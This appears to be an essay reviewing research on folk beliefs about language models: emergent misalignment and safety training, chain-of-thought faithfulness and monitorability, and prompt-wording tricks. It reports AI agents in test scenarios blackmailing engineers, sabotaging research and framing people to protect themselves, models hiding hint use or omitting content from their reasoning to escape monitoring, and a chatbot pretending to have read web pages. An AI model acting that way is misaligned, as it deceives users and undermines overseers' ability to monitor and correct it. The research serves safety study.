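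Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's activity on a test question before the narrow training partly predicted how misaligned its answers to that question were afterwards. This correlation fits Nadaf's account.

Broad changes in behaviour can also leave parts of a model intact. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice raised its misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty benchmark from 56.3% to 46.2%. The researchers then added a direction that represented honesty in the original model to the misaligned one. The honesty score rose to 79.4%, higher than before the training, and misaligned answers fell to 24.2%. The direction could still be used to control honesty after the training.

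The rates in these experiments are not comparable. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* notes that the same answers can yield substantially different rates depending on the judge or the threshold. It also notes that researchers still disagree about why the effects of narrow training spread.

### Teaching a model why

Good behaviour can spread too, depending on the training data. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) worked on a failure that Anthropic had found in its Claude 4 models. In fictional scenarios, a model acting as an agent could protect itself or its goal by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did such things in 22% of runs. The researchers trained copies of it on different data.

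| Extra training data | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, with only good behaviour kept (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with answers that explain the ethical reasons | about 3% |
| The same, scaled up to 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas (3 million tokens) | about 1% |
| The advice data without the final rewriting of the answers | 19% |

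In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the model only talks about it, whereas in the test the model has to act. Training on the advice data still worked as well as 28 times as much training on scenarios like the test. It also gave the best overall result on a separate automated audit covering many other kinds of misbehaviour. Training on those scenarios improved the test score without reducing misbehaviour on such audits. Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them.

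The last row of the table, however, shows that the advice data hardly helped without the final rewriting step. In that step, Claude revised each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. So training on advice doesn't generalize just because the advice is about dilemmas. The quality of the reasoning in the answers seems to matter more.

This may also explain why the effects of training on insecure code spread so easily when those of training on good behaviour often don't. Many different characters would refuse to blackmail an engineer, including one that merely recognises the test, so refusing reveals little about character, though an answer that gives the reasons reveals more. In the insecure code experiments, too, whether the misbehaviour spread depended largely on the apparent reason for the code. No single experiment has tested this explanation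 for both good and bad behaviour.

Some findings by Kutasov and colleagues fit the mask image. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Even after training on documents about the constitution, models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. The researchers believe that where safety training has gaps, a model behaves like the AIs in its pretraining text, including those in science fiction.

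However, further training could change the behaviour the model fell back on. When the researchers trained base models on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs, blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The benefit of the constitution documents also lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that training also targeted harmless behaviour, so it was a mild test of durability. In a separate project on automating alignment research, Anthropic did not test whether improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

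### Three meanings of "deep"

People who call safety training thin may mean that it is easy to undo, that it affects only situations like those in training, or that it changes little inside the model. One of these can be true without the others.

Emergent misalignment spreads very widely, but in studies that Betley and colleagues review, further training on a few harmless examples notably reduced it, even when they came from one unrelated subject. So a broad change can still be easy to undo, though how easy also depends on the method. Nadaf edited a misaligned model's weights directly in three different ways, and the misaligned tendency remained each time.

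The amount of internal change does not reliably predict whether safety training will survive later training or work in unfamiliar situations. Reinforcement learning on mathematics left most token probabilities almost unchanged but multiplied a model's accuracy. In the Llama model trained on bad financial advice, the honesty direction still worked while behaviour changed across many subjects. A developer who wants to know whether safety training will hold therefore has to test for both properties separately.

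### Verdict: both versions fail, but safety training can be narrow

Post-training teaches more than style, since models kept improving at mathematics and multi-step reasoning long after their style had settled. The narrower claim that a strong base model often needs little added information to perform a task well still holds.

The mask version is wrong that training leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Training on one narrow task changed behaviour on unrelated questions in several model families, and training on stories changed what a model does where its safety training has gaps. The image is right that a trained character may not hold in every situation. But these experiments give no support to the stronger idea that a hostile character lies under the assistant, and the models that lost their refusals without becoming broadly malicious are evidence against it.

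## Does written reasoning show how the model reached its answer?

Many recent models also learned in post-training to write out long reasoning before they answer. If that reasoning were an accurate record of how a model reached its answer, anyone could read it to find out, without probes or interventions.

People commonly hold one of three beliefs about a model's written reasoning. The first is that the written steps are the computation that produced the answer. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) gives an idea of how common this belief is among researchers, estimating that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that built written reasoning into a model or dataset also treated it as a way to interpret the model. A more cynical belief is that the text justifies, after the fact, an answer the model reached in some other way. The third, intermediate belief is that the text is incomplete but useful evidence.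 Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) take roughly this position in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They recommend reading models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but expect this to miss some and warn that the opportunity may not last.

All three possibilities are consistent with how models generate text. A model does a limited amount of computation for each token, and the token then becomes part of its input. Once it has written "17 × 6 = 102", it can use 102 in later steps without recalculating it. But the model doesn't have to use what it wrote, or write down everything it used.

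Researchers call reasoning faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the answer. They test this mainly by adding a hint to the question or altering the written steps. The three beliefs predict different results for these tests.

| Belief | A planted hint changes the answer | Someone alters a written step |
|---|---|---|
| The steps are the computation | The reasoning mentions the hint | The answer changes to match |
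| The steps are an after-the-fact story | The reasoning gives other grounds | The answer stays the same |
| The steps are incomplete evidence | The reasoning may omit the hint, mainly when using it takes no work | The answer changes on some tasks, mainly those the model can't do without writing |

### The hint test

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, use a typical version of the hint test:

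1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question. Suppose it answers B.
2. They pick one of the other options at random, say D, and ask again with the sentence "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is D" in front of the question.
3. They keep the case only if the model now answers D.
4. They check whether the new reasoning mentions the professor's suggestion. If it doesn't, the test counts the reasoning as unfaithful.

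The test goes back to Turpin and colleagues' work in 2023, before companies trained models specifically to reason at length. Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* how the team biased models towards particular answers, for example by attributing an answer to an authority or by making the correct answers in the worked examples follow a pattern. These cues changed the models' answers on a set of difficult reasoning tasks, but the written explanations did not mention the cues.

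Even in reasoning models, the written reasoning often leaves out information that changed the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of these models with six kinds of hint: an expert's opinion, an earlier answer to stay consistent with, a visual pattern marking one option, metadata containing the answer, code for a supposed grading function, and a message saying that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. According to Young, when a hint had changed the answer, it appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning only 25% of the time and in DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint was also longer on average, so length is not a sign of completeness.

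Chen and colleagues also studied a model that exploited hints more often to earn reward after being trained by reinforcement learning. The model mentioned exploiting the hints in less than 2% of cases.

Young repeated the test on twelve open models from nine families, asking each model 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of the six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, about 29% of the hinted runs. Individual models acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of these cases. Training method and model family predicted this rate better than model size did.

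These percentages depend heavily on who or what judges the cases. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The percentages also depend on which text the researcher reads, since many products separate a model's reasoning from the answer they show the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) counts 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced one of twelve open models. The model acknowledged the hint only in its reasoning in 55.4% of these cases, only in its answer in 0.5%, in both in about 32%, and in neither in 11.8%.

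Young found a similar gap and suggests that models recognise the hint's influence but systematically suppress it in the answer. The gap could also arise without suppression, because an answer is usually a short summary that leaves out most of the reasoning. Either way, the figures show that someone who reads only the answer will miss most of what the reasoning contains.

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that reach the correct answer to a mathematics problem through a plainly illogical step, which they present as sound. Human checkers confirmed such steps in 13 of 69 questions for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning, in 5 of 114 with it, and in 2 of 172 for DeepSeek-R1.

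The researchers then asked the models, in a separate chat, to judge the steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged an illogical step in all 13 questions, and the researchers take this as a sign that the strongest models are aware of such errors. But Claude also flagged a step in 40 of the other 56 questions, so it may call many steps illogical.

### Altering the reasoning

When Yaldiz and colleagues swapped in reasoning that led to the opposite answer, the model nearly always switched its answer. This suggests that the written steps were not just an explanation made up afterward. Lanham and colleagues had found more mixed results in 2023. According to Young, they cut Claude models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it and paraphrased it, and the effect on the answer varied substantially from task to task.

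Zaman and Srivastava focused on cases that the hint test counts as unfaithful, in which a hint changed the model's answer but the written reasoning did not mention the hint. When they replaced all of the reasoning with three dots, more than 20% of the answers changed in many settings, and 60% changed in one. So the reasoning affected the answer in some of these cases, although in most settings the majority of answers stayed the same.

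A second experiment shows how a hint can work through reasoning that never mentions it. The researchers took the reasoning a model had written after seeing the hint, attached it to the original question without the hint, and calculated

indirect effect = P(hinted answer | plain question, reasoning written with the hint) − P(hinted answer | plain question, ordinary reasoning)

Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 10% after the ordinary reasoning and 40% after the reasoning written with the hint. The question is the same both times, so the 30-point difference must come from the reasoning text. With the professor hint, this effect was clearly above zero in all three small models and on all three question sets.

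The researchers also measured the direct effect by adding the hint to the question while keeping the ordinary reasoning. The direct effect was generally larger when metadata gave the answer away, and the indirect effect was larger when black squares marked the hinted option. So the same model's reasoning can be closer to an after-the-fact story with one kind of hint than with another.

The forum post *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* offers an explanation for the indirect effect. Reasoning involves many small choices, and hidden information can bias them toward one answer while every step still sounds plausible. A reader looking for a logical gap may find none, even though the steps contributed to the answer.

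Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much apparently unfaithful reasoning is only incomplete. Part of their case is that models often mention the hint if they get more attempts. Gemma 3 4B mentioned the professor at least once in 16 attempts on close to 90% of the questions, while the two Llama models stayed below 50%. This is weaker evidence than it looks. A model that mentions the hint in only 13% of its attempts, independently each time, will mention it at least once in 16 attempts with probability

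1 − 0.87^16 ≈ 89%

Someone who reads a single attempt would still usually see no mention of the professor. With the metadata and black-square hints, extra attempts hardly raised the small models' chance of mentioning the hint at least once. Zaman and Srivastava take this as a sign that the increase with the professor hint was not luck, but the curve would also be nearly flat if each attempt had a very low chance of mentioning the hint.

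Their automatic judge was also poor at detecting mentions, with a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%, so they repeated the three-dots test on cases where the text contained no words from the hint. The conclusion held. The indirect effect is their best evidence because it doesn't rely on a mention in one attempt to draw conclusions about another.

### When using the hint takes work

The professor's sentence gives the answer away, so a model can use it without writing anything. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* bases its reply to the hint test on this point and treats written reasoning as a scratchpad rather than a narrative. A model should leave traces on the scratchpad when a task is too hard to do without it, and the reasoning that most worries safety researchers, such as planning sabotage, is probably that hard.

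To test the idea, METR first replaced the multiple-choice questions with mathematics problems whose answers are whole numbers, and kept only those that a model had failed in all ten attempts. If the model then got the right answer with a clue, it had almost certainly used the clue rather than guessed.

Next, METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. In one, an email contains a brainteaser about a donkey that eats 3 inches of a piece of pasta and has 8 inches left. According to the reply, the target answer is the brainteaser's solution plus 4. The model has to work out that the pasta was 11 inches long, then add 4 to get 15.

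METR measured how well each model could decode each clue without written reasoning. It classed a clue as trivial if the model gave the right answer a probability of at least 99%, and as requiring written reasoning if the probability was 1% or less. All three clues that METR copied from Anthropic's tests, including the professor's opinion, were trivial for every model.

The results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B differed greatly from those of the original test. In 21,272 runs with clues that required written reasoning, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed the steps for decoding it. METR also used OpenAI's o3 to classify, from the reasoning, whether a model had used a clue, without showing o3 the clue. It correctly flagged 99.3% of the runs that had used one and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that had not. Even for trivial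 clues, it caught 99% of the runs that used them on average, perhaps because it is easy to spot when a model suddenly arrives at the answer to a problem it can't solve.

METR's figures depend on a generous definition of faithfulness. In its example, the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". The model writes that in a dream it had to multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. METR counts this as faithful under the generous definition because the written reasoning includes the calculation, even though the model made up where it came from. Under a stricter definition, which requires the model to acknowledge the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even when the clues were hard.

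*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes which steps a model took from why it gave its answer, two questions that this example combines. A model may have to write down its arithmetic but not its reason for doing it. METR's experiment is strong evidence about which steps a model took, but much weaker evidence about why.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of the clues more than 85% of the time, so METR wrote a prompt to make the models use them. That prompt may also have made the models discuss the clues more openly than they otherwise would.

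### Harder problems without visible work

METR's reply covers tasks that a model can't do without written reasoning, but the newest models can do much more without it. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

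One of the institute's tests gave models mathematics problems and allowed no written working. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, whereas earlier models had only solved problems that would take about 6 minutes at most. These times are estimates of how hard the problems are, not of how long the models took.

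To solve a problem that would take the student 20 minutes, an earlier model had to write out its working, so its text had to contain that working in some form. GPT-6 Astra may be able to solve the same problem without writing, in which case its text can leave the working out. METR's argument is still valid, but it no longer applies to that problem.

The institute also found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The tests used explicit instructions, so they don't show how often models do this in ordinary use. The institute still considers monitoring useful, especially for behaviour that requires long reasoning.

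Pretraining seems to be part of the cause. In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), Jeffrey Wang, Aiden Low and colleagues studied how well models reason without writing and how well they control what they write. Models reasoned better without writing when the base model predicted text better (had lower perplexity), and some changes to the network's design also helped. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control over the written reasoning. The researchers call both measures imperfect stand-ins for how easy a model is to monitor, but they expect monitoring through written reasoning to get harder as models become more capable.

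A link with perplexity makes sense, because human writers skip steps. If a textbook goes straight from an equation to its solution, a base model can predict the solution well only by working out the missing steps internally, so pretraining rewards it for doing so.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that models built on base models with lower perplexity can do more without written reasoning. This is a correlation, and base models with lower perplexity are often larger too, so it can't show that better prediction is what matters. The same post cites reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a network that passes its internal activity through the same layers several times before it writes a token. That would give it more computation per token and less need for a scratchpad.

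### Why the answer can change with the next model

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that models had little control over their reasoning and described this as reassuring. By December, UK AISI was reporting that models' control had clearly improved. The two used different tests, so the size of the change is uncertain. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in the post *Astra is hard to monitor*, also reports that the model's reasoning contains less information about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did.

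In 2025, a paper by Korbak and colleagues asked developers to consider how their decisions affect what written reasoning reveals. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that OpenAI's chief scientist was a co-author of that paper.

Those decisions include how to reward a model. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) shows that a badly specified reward can make a model's reasoning less informative. It also lists other possible causes, such as penalising a model for what a monitor finds in its reasoning or accidentally letting the reasoning affect the model's grade. Two equally capable models could therefore differ in how much their reasoning reveals.

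Training can also make reasoning more informative. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of post-training that rewards a model when its reasoning carries more information about its output. They tried it on three models that had been deliberately trained to make their reasoning harder to monitor, and monitoring improved in all three. It is unknown whether the extra stage would offset the effect of better pretraining in the largest models.

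Hint tests can stop working, because they need models that follow hints. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mostly ignored the hints when METR tested it, and Anthropic ran into the same problem with Claude Opus 4. If a newer model mentions a hint in the few cases where it follows one, we learn little about its reasoning in general.

### Verdict: written reasoning is incomplete evidence

Tests contradict the belief that a model's written steps are its computation. Hints changed answers in many models without appearing in the text, and GPT-6 Astra can solve fairly hard problems without writing out any steps. Replacing the reasoning changed the answer in several model families, so the steps are not always just an after-the-fact story either. That description is still fair in some cases, especially when a hint gives the answer away.

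Testing supports a narrower version of the belief that written reasoning is incomplete but useful evidence. In the three 2025 models METR tested, written reasoning was useful evidence of the steps the models took on tasks they couldn't do without writing, but it didn't reliably show their reasons. Extending this finding to a newer model requires measuring what that model can do without writing.

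## How do practitioners come to hold these beliefs?

Many people who hold folk theories about language models use the models every day and have seen thousands of answers. Prompt-writing advice is a good case for studying how so much experience can mislead, because a researcher can easily test it by asking a model the same question with and without the recommended words.

Much of this advice rests on the theory that a model tries harder when the user flatters it, threatens it or tells it that it is an expert. If the theory is right, such prompts should make answers more accurate across most questions and models.

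Some developers build the theory into products. *Prompts Are Programs Too!* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 developers who write prompts that run inside software. One had tried to stop a model from revealing its instructions by adding what the developer called "a very light threat", a warning that a leak would get them both into trouble.

### Flattery, insults and threats

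The best-known evidence that rude prompts work better comes from a small experiment by Dobariya and Kumar (2025). *Mind Your Tone* tested GPT-4o on 50 multiple-choice questions, each written in five tones, and ran every version ten times. Accuracy rose steadily from 80.8% for very polite prompts to 84.8% for very rude ones, such as "Hey gofer, figure this out."

On 50 questions, four percentage points is two questions. The differences were statistically significant, but the tests compared ten runs of the same 50 questions. They show that the gap would probably recur on those questions, not that it would appear on others. Suppose the effect of rudeness varies between questions with a standard deviation of 20 points. The average effect over 50 questions then has a standard error of

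20 / √50 ≈ 2.8 points

so a gap of four points could easily come from the choice of questions. ChatGPT also wrote both the questions and the answer key, and some of GPT-4o's "mistakes" may be mistakes in the key. And every prompt, including the very rude ones, contained the sentence "Please answer this multiple-choice question."

The same two researchers later ran a much larger test. *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Dobariya, 2026) used 570 MMLU questions, four models and seven openings of similar length, again with ten runs each. The flattering opening praised the model's "infinite wisdom", and the threatening one warned that a wrong answer would get its environment wiped and permanently terminated. The table gives the average accuracy.

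| Opening | GPT-4o | GPT-5-nano | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 88.6% | 86.3% | 89.2% | 86.8% |
| Very polite | 88.5% | 86.3% | 88.5% | 86.5% |
| Polite | 88.7% | 86.2% | 89.0% | 87.7% |
| Neutral | 87.8% | 86.4% | 90.1% | 88.3% |
| Rude | 89.0% | 86.8% | 87.7% | 85.3% |
| Very rude | 88.2% | 87.0% | 87.7% | 86.0% |
| Threatening | 88.7% | 86.9% | 88.6% | 87.0% |

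GPT-4o had been four points more accurate with very rude prompts than with very polite ones, but in the later test it was 0.3 points less accurate. The later test used different wording and required the models to show their reasoning, so it was not an exact repetition. Compared with the neutral opening, the threat raised accuracy by less than a point in the two OpenAI models and lowered it by more than a point in the two Gemini models. Flattery helped only GPT-4o.

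Most of these gaps are too small to support advice about other questions. With 570 questions, the calculation above gives a standard error of 0.8 points. The three-point gap between the neutral and rude openings in Flash-Lite is more likely to be real. Kumar and Dobariya found 25 questions that this model got wrong after the rude opening and right after the neutral one, often because it had taken a shortcut in its reasoning. Given the totals, about eight questions must have had the opposite result.

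Tone had a much larger effect on answer length, which varied by up to 44.3% within one model. GPT-4o wrote the most after flattery, with 291 tokens per answer compared with 223 after the rude opening. That counts as "trying harder" if the phrase means writing out more reasoning, but GPT-4o's accuracy was slightly higher after the rude opening. The rude opening also includes an instruction not to "give any extra text", so GPT-4o may have written less because of that instruction rather than the tone.

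### Emotional prefixes

A user can also express a feeling without insulting or praising the model. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models on questions from six benchmarks, preceded by a short sentence expressing happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise. In most combinations of model and benchmark, accuracy barely changed. It varied most on questions about social situations, where the same emotion could raise one model's accuracy and lower another's.

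Stronger wording, such as "I am extremely afraid" instead of "I am afraid", made little difference on medical exam questions. In a check on 219 of these questions with one model, it also made little difference whether people or GPT-4o had written the emotional sentences.

In a further test on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, emotional sentences affected Llama 3.3's accuracy less than paraphrasing did. The model got 95.0% right without an emotional sentence and between 94.6% and 95.1% with one in front. When the researchers also paraphrased the problems, its accuracy fell to between 87.2% and 93.3%. The other three models in the test also lost accuracy with paraphrasing, which, unlike adding an emotional sentence, can blur a detail that the calculation needs.

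Zhao and colleagues argue that emotion still carries a usable signal. They trained a small network to pick one of the six emotions for each question. On all five benchmarks where they tried it, the network did at least as well as the average score from using a single emotion for every question. This doesn't show that the network matched emotions to questions, because a network that always picked the single best emotion would also beat that average.

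### Telling a model that it is an expert

A role such as "You are an experienced cardiologist" differs from a threat because it can indicate what kind of answer the user wants. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested such roles on 1,140 open-ended questions about medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. GPT-4o mini answered each question with no role, with a general expert role, and with a more detailed role picked automatically from a list of 38. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then scored the answers from 1 to 5 without being shown which prompt had produced them.

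| Prompt | Accuracy | Depth of expertise | Clarity | Average of all six scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 4.05 | 3.64 | 4.90 | 4.39 |
| General expert | 4.05 | 3.82 | 4.72 | 4.37 |
| Detailed role, best method of picking | 4.01 | 3.92 | 4.55 | 4.38 |

The roles made answers deeper but less clear, and the judge did not rate the answers as more accurate. The detailed role scored slightly better than no role on requests for advice (4.40 against 4.38) and worse on requests for an explanation (4.32 against 4.44). Someone with chest pain may want the caution and structure of a specialist's reply, but these make it harder to explain how interest rates affect inflation.

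This result suggests one way the belief could form. A user who adds the role gets a longer answer with more professional vocabulary. The answer reads like the work of an expert, and a user who can't check the facts may take that style as a sign that they are more reliable.

The judge in this experiment was a language model without an answer key, so its accuracy scores are weak evidence. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open models on 27 tasks with checkable answers. Expert roles did better here, and either improved accuracy or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the kind of role. But when the prompt gave Gemma 2 27B a very narrow speciality, accuracy fell on 22% of the tasks and rose on 11%.

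The researchers also gave the models irrelevant details, such as a name or a favourite colour, and in the worst case accuracy dropped by almost 30 points. Because they measured the effect of the most harmful name or colour for each task, some decline would appear by chance, but not one that large. A favourite colour gives a model no reason to try less hard. If it can change the results that much, an improvement after "you are an expert" is poor evidence that the model tried harder.

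Flattery, threats and expert roles do not generally improve a model's accuracy, contrary to the theory that they make it try harder. An expert role does change the style and depth of an answer, and on some tasks it also improves accuracy. These experiments used small or older models, though nothing in them suggests that one tone would work best across newer ones.

### Why a useless trick seems to work

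A change in a prompt's wording can have large effects on individual questions even when its average effect is near zero. *Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) compared "Please answer the following question" with "I order you to answer the following question". GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each answered 198 very hard science questions, 100 times with each wording.

Saying "please" raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 61 percentage points on one question and lowered it by 63 on another. On at least 20 of the 198 questions, accuracy differed by 22 points or more between the two wordings. Each wording was tried 100 times per question, so chance can't explain the largest gaps. Over the whole set, however, the differences almost cancelled out. Two models were each compared on three standards of success, and only one of the six comparisons was significant. GPT-4o mini got more questions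 right in most of its attempts when the prompt was polite, while GPT-4o tended to do better with the other wording.

Suppose politeness raises the chance of a correct answer from 20% to 80% on question A and lowers it from 80% to 20% on question B. A user picks one of the questions and asks it twice, once politely and once not. If they pick question A, there is a 64% chance (0.8 × 0.8) that the polite prompt succeeds and the other fails.

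| What the user sees | Question A | Question B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the polite prompt works | 64% | 4% | 34% |
| Only the commanding prompt works | 4% | 64% | 34% |
| No difference | 32% | 32% | 32% |

If 1,000 people test politeness, half on each of two questions, about 340 will see it work and 340 will see it fail. Both groups see a real effect, but politeness makes no difference on average.

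A more careful test can make the mistake worse if it only repeats the same question. A user who asks question A ten times in each wording will typically get eight correct answers with "please" and two without. These results are evidence that "please" helps on question A, but the user may take them as solid evidence that politeness helps in general. Testing that requires many different questions.

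Even a trick that has no effect on any question can seem to work, because people usually try one after the model has failed. Suppose a model gets a question right half the time, whatever the wording. A user who adds "please" only after a wrong answer will see an improvement half the time and never a decline. Asking again without "please" would have worked just as well. Questions that a model gets right only some of the time are common. In the standard version of the test, GPT-4o got 17.7% of the questions right in most of its 100 attempts but not all.

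Wording can still matter for ordinary reasons. Telling GPT-4o how to format its answer raised the share of questions it got right in all 100 attempts by 8.6 percentage points. The instruction made no significant difference to the share it got right in most attempts, so it seems to have made the model's answers more consistent without increasing its knowledge.

### What everyday use teaches

The 20 developers Liang and colleagues interviewed learned mostly by trial and error. Each started with a belief about the model, wrote a prompt, looked at the output, and revised both the belief and the prompt. Some read single outputs, and some tracked scores.

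The resulting beliefs could contradict each other. Nine developers put worked examples in their prompts to get better results, while three others believed that examples make a model copy them too closely. Each belief may hold for the task on which the developer formed it. Eleven of the 20 said they were not always confident in their understanding of the model, and one developer described the work as "a science of faith". Even developers who had written dozens of prompts struggled to predict what a model would do.

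Practitioners filled some gaps in their knowledge with official guides, blogs, and advice from colleagues and other users' posts. Several developers doubted that such advice improved their prompts, but one followed it anyway, assuming the experts knew better. Claims can also spread with no test behind them, such as the claim that models use confident words 34% more often when they are wrong. Research papers sometimes lack the necessary tests too. Luz de Araujo and colleagues reviewed 21 papers that gave models a role to improve performance and found that some had not tested the same model without one. Fifteen of the papers tested only OpenAI models.

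Five of the developers asked the model to explain its output. One found that seeing the model's "thought process" let them reason about the model. The hint tests showed that such an explanation can leave out what changed the answer, so a developer who relies on it may replace one folk theory with another based on the model's explanation.

Assistants can confirm a false belief more directly. In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025) studied 11,429 conversations about Python programming, held in 2023 and 2024 with a free chatbot that could only read and write text. It could not open web pages, run code, produce images or remember earlier conversations. A language model flagged 754 conversations in which the user might have assumed it could do one of these things, and the researchers confirmed 450 by hand.

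The chatbot explicitly refused in only a minority of these cases. In others it answered with a caveat, or responded as if it had done what the user asked. Among the most common misconceptions, refusals were rarest where a convincing response was easiest to make up. For example, if a user pastes the address of a documentation page and asks for a summary, the model can guess the contents from the words in the address. A plausible summary will leave the user believing that the model can read web pages.

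The 450 conversations are about 4% of the total, but that share does not measure how many users were mistaken. Some may have made an impossible request just to see what would happen, and others may have held a false belief that never showed in their messages. A belief that is false of one product can also be true of another. The belief that "the chatbot can run my code" was true for paying ChatGPT users after OpenAI gave them a tool for running Python in 2023, but it was still false for chatbots without one.

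### How well do experts predict results?

Researchers have more training than most users, and they compare methods for a living. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025), 25 specialists in language processing read descriptions of pairs of research ideas with the same goal and predicted which idea in each pair had done better in experiments. Five specialists judged each pair, and 68% of the specialists had published on the topic they judged.

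The experts' majority vote picked the better idea in 22 of 45 pairs (48.9%), about the same as random guessing. This figure is for the group's vote, not the average expert. With so few pairs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 63%, so the experts may have had some skill. Taking only the best expert on each topic gives 60%, but the researchers chose those experts by their scores on the same pairs, which inflates the result.

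Individual experts agreed with the majority vote 75.1% of the time, which is not much more than guessing would produce. Five people tossing coins would agree with their majority 69% of the time on average, because each person's own vote counts towards the majority. The experts mostly did not share one wrong theory of what works, but they did share at least one bias, since they were often misled when the more mathematically complex idea in a pair was the worse one.

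The outcomes were partly predictable. Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs with known results and let it search older papers. It then chose correctly in 29 of the 45 pairs and in 77% of a full test set of 1,585 pairs. Without this training, it did no better than chance. Published results therefore contain patterns that help predict new ones, but a researcher may see too few clear outcomes to learn those patterns from experience.

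The emergent misalignment paper offers a second test of expert foresight, because its authors surveyed researchers before releasing it. *On Emergent Misalignment*, a blog post about the paper and the reactions to it, quotes co-author Owain Evans describing the survey. Researchers saw a long list of possible experimental results, including the real ones, and judged how surprising each would be. They found the real results highly surprising, especially the praise of Hitler and the hostility to humans.

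*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) describes the survey as a pre-registered survey of experts that failed to predict the effect. Evans calls it "a little survey" in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*. None of these accounts gives the number of respondents or their ratings, and no fuller write-up has turned up. Hiding the real results in a list was a good precaution against hindsight bias. But the survey concerned a result that had already surprised the researchers who discovered it, so it can't show how often experts are wrong about ordinary experiments.

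After the release, some people on Twitter said they had expected the effect. The blog post argues that most of them were misremembering what they had thought. The forum user janus asked why nobody who found the result obvious had ever mentioned it. One commentator had made a prediction, but only that changing some of a model's preferences would change others in unpredictable ways. This kind of hindsight protects a folk theory because people who hold it can count each new result as a success without having predicted it.

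### A real behaviour with the wrong cause

Janus had already made a well-known mistake about the cause of a model's behaviour, and corrected it in public. In November 2022, janus published *Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF* on LessWrong. Mode collapse means that a model gives nearly the same answer every time, where a base model would give many different ones. The post described this in OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which, for example, strongly favoured a few numbers when asked for a random one.

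The observations in Janus's post were sound, but the model had not gone through RLHF. OpenAI's documentation later described its training as supervised fine-tuning on answers written by people and on model outputs that raters had given the top score. This training used human judgment but no reward model or reinforcement learning. Janus removed RLHF from the title and added a correction at the top of the post.

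In that correction, janus tried to reconstruct how the assumption had come to seem certain. For months, janus had discussed the model's odd behaviour "due to RLHF" with dozens of people, including some who seemed likely to know how OpenAI had trained it. None of them objected, and janus took their silence as confirmation. Many other people were writing the same thing at the time.

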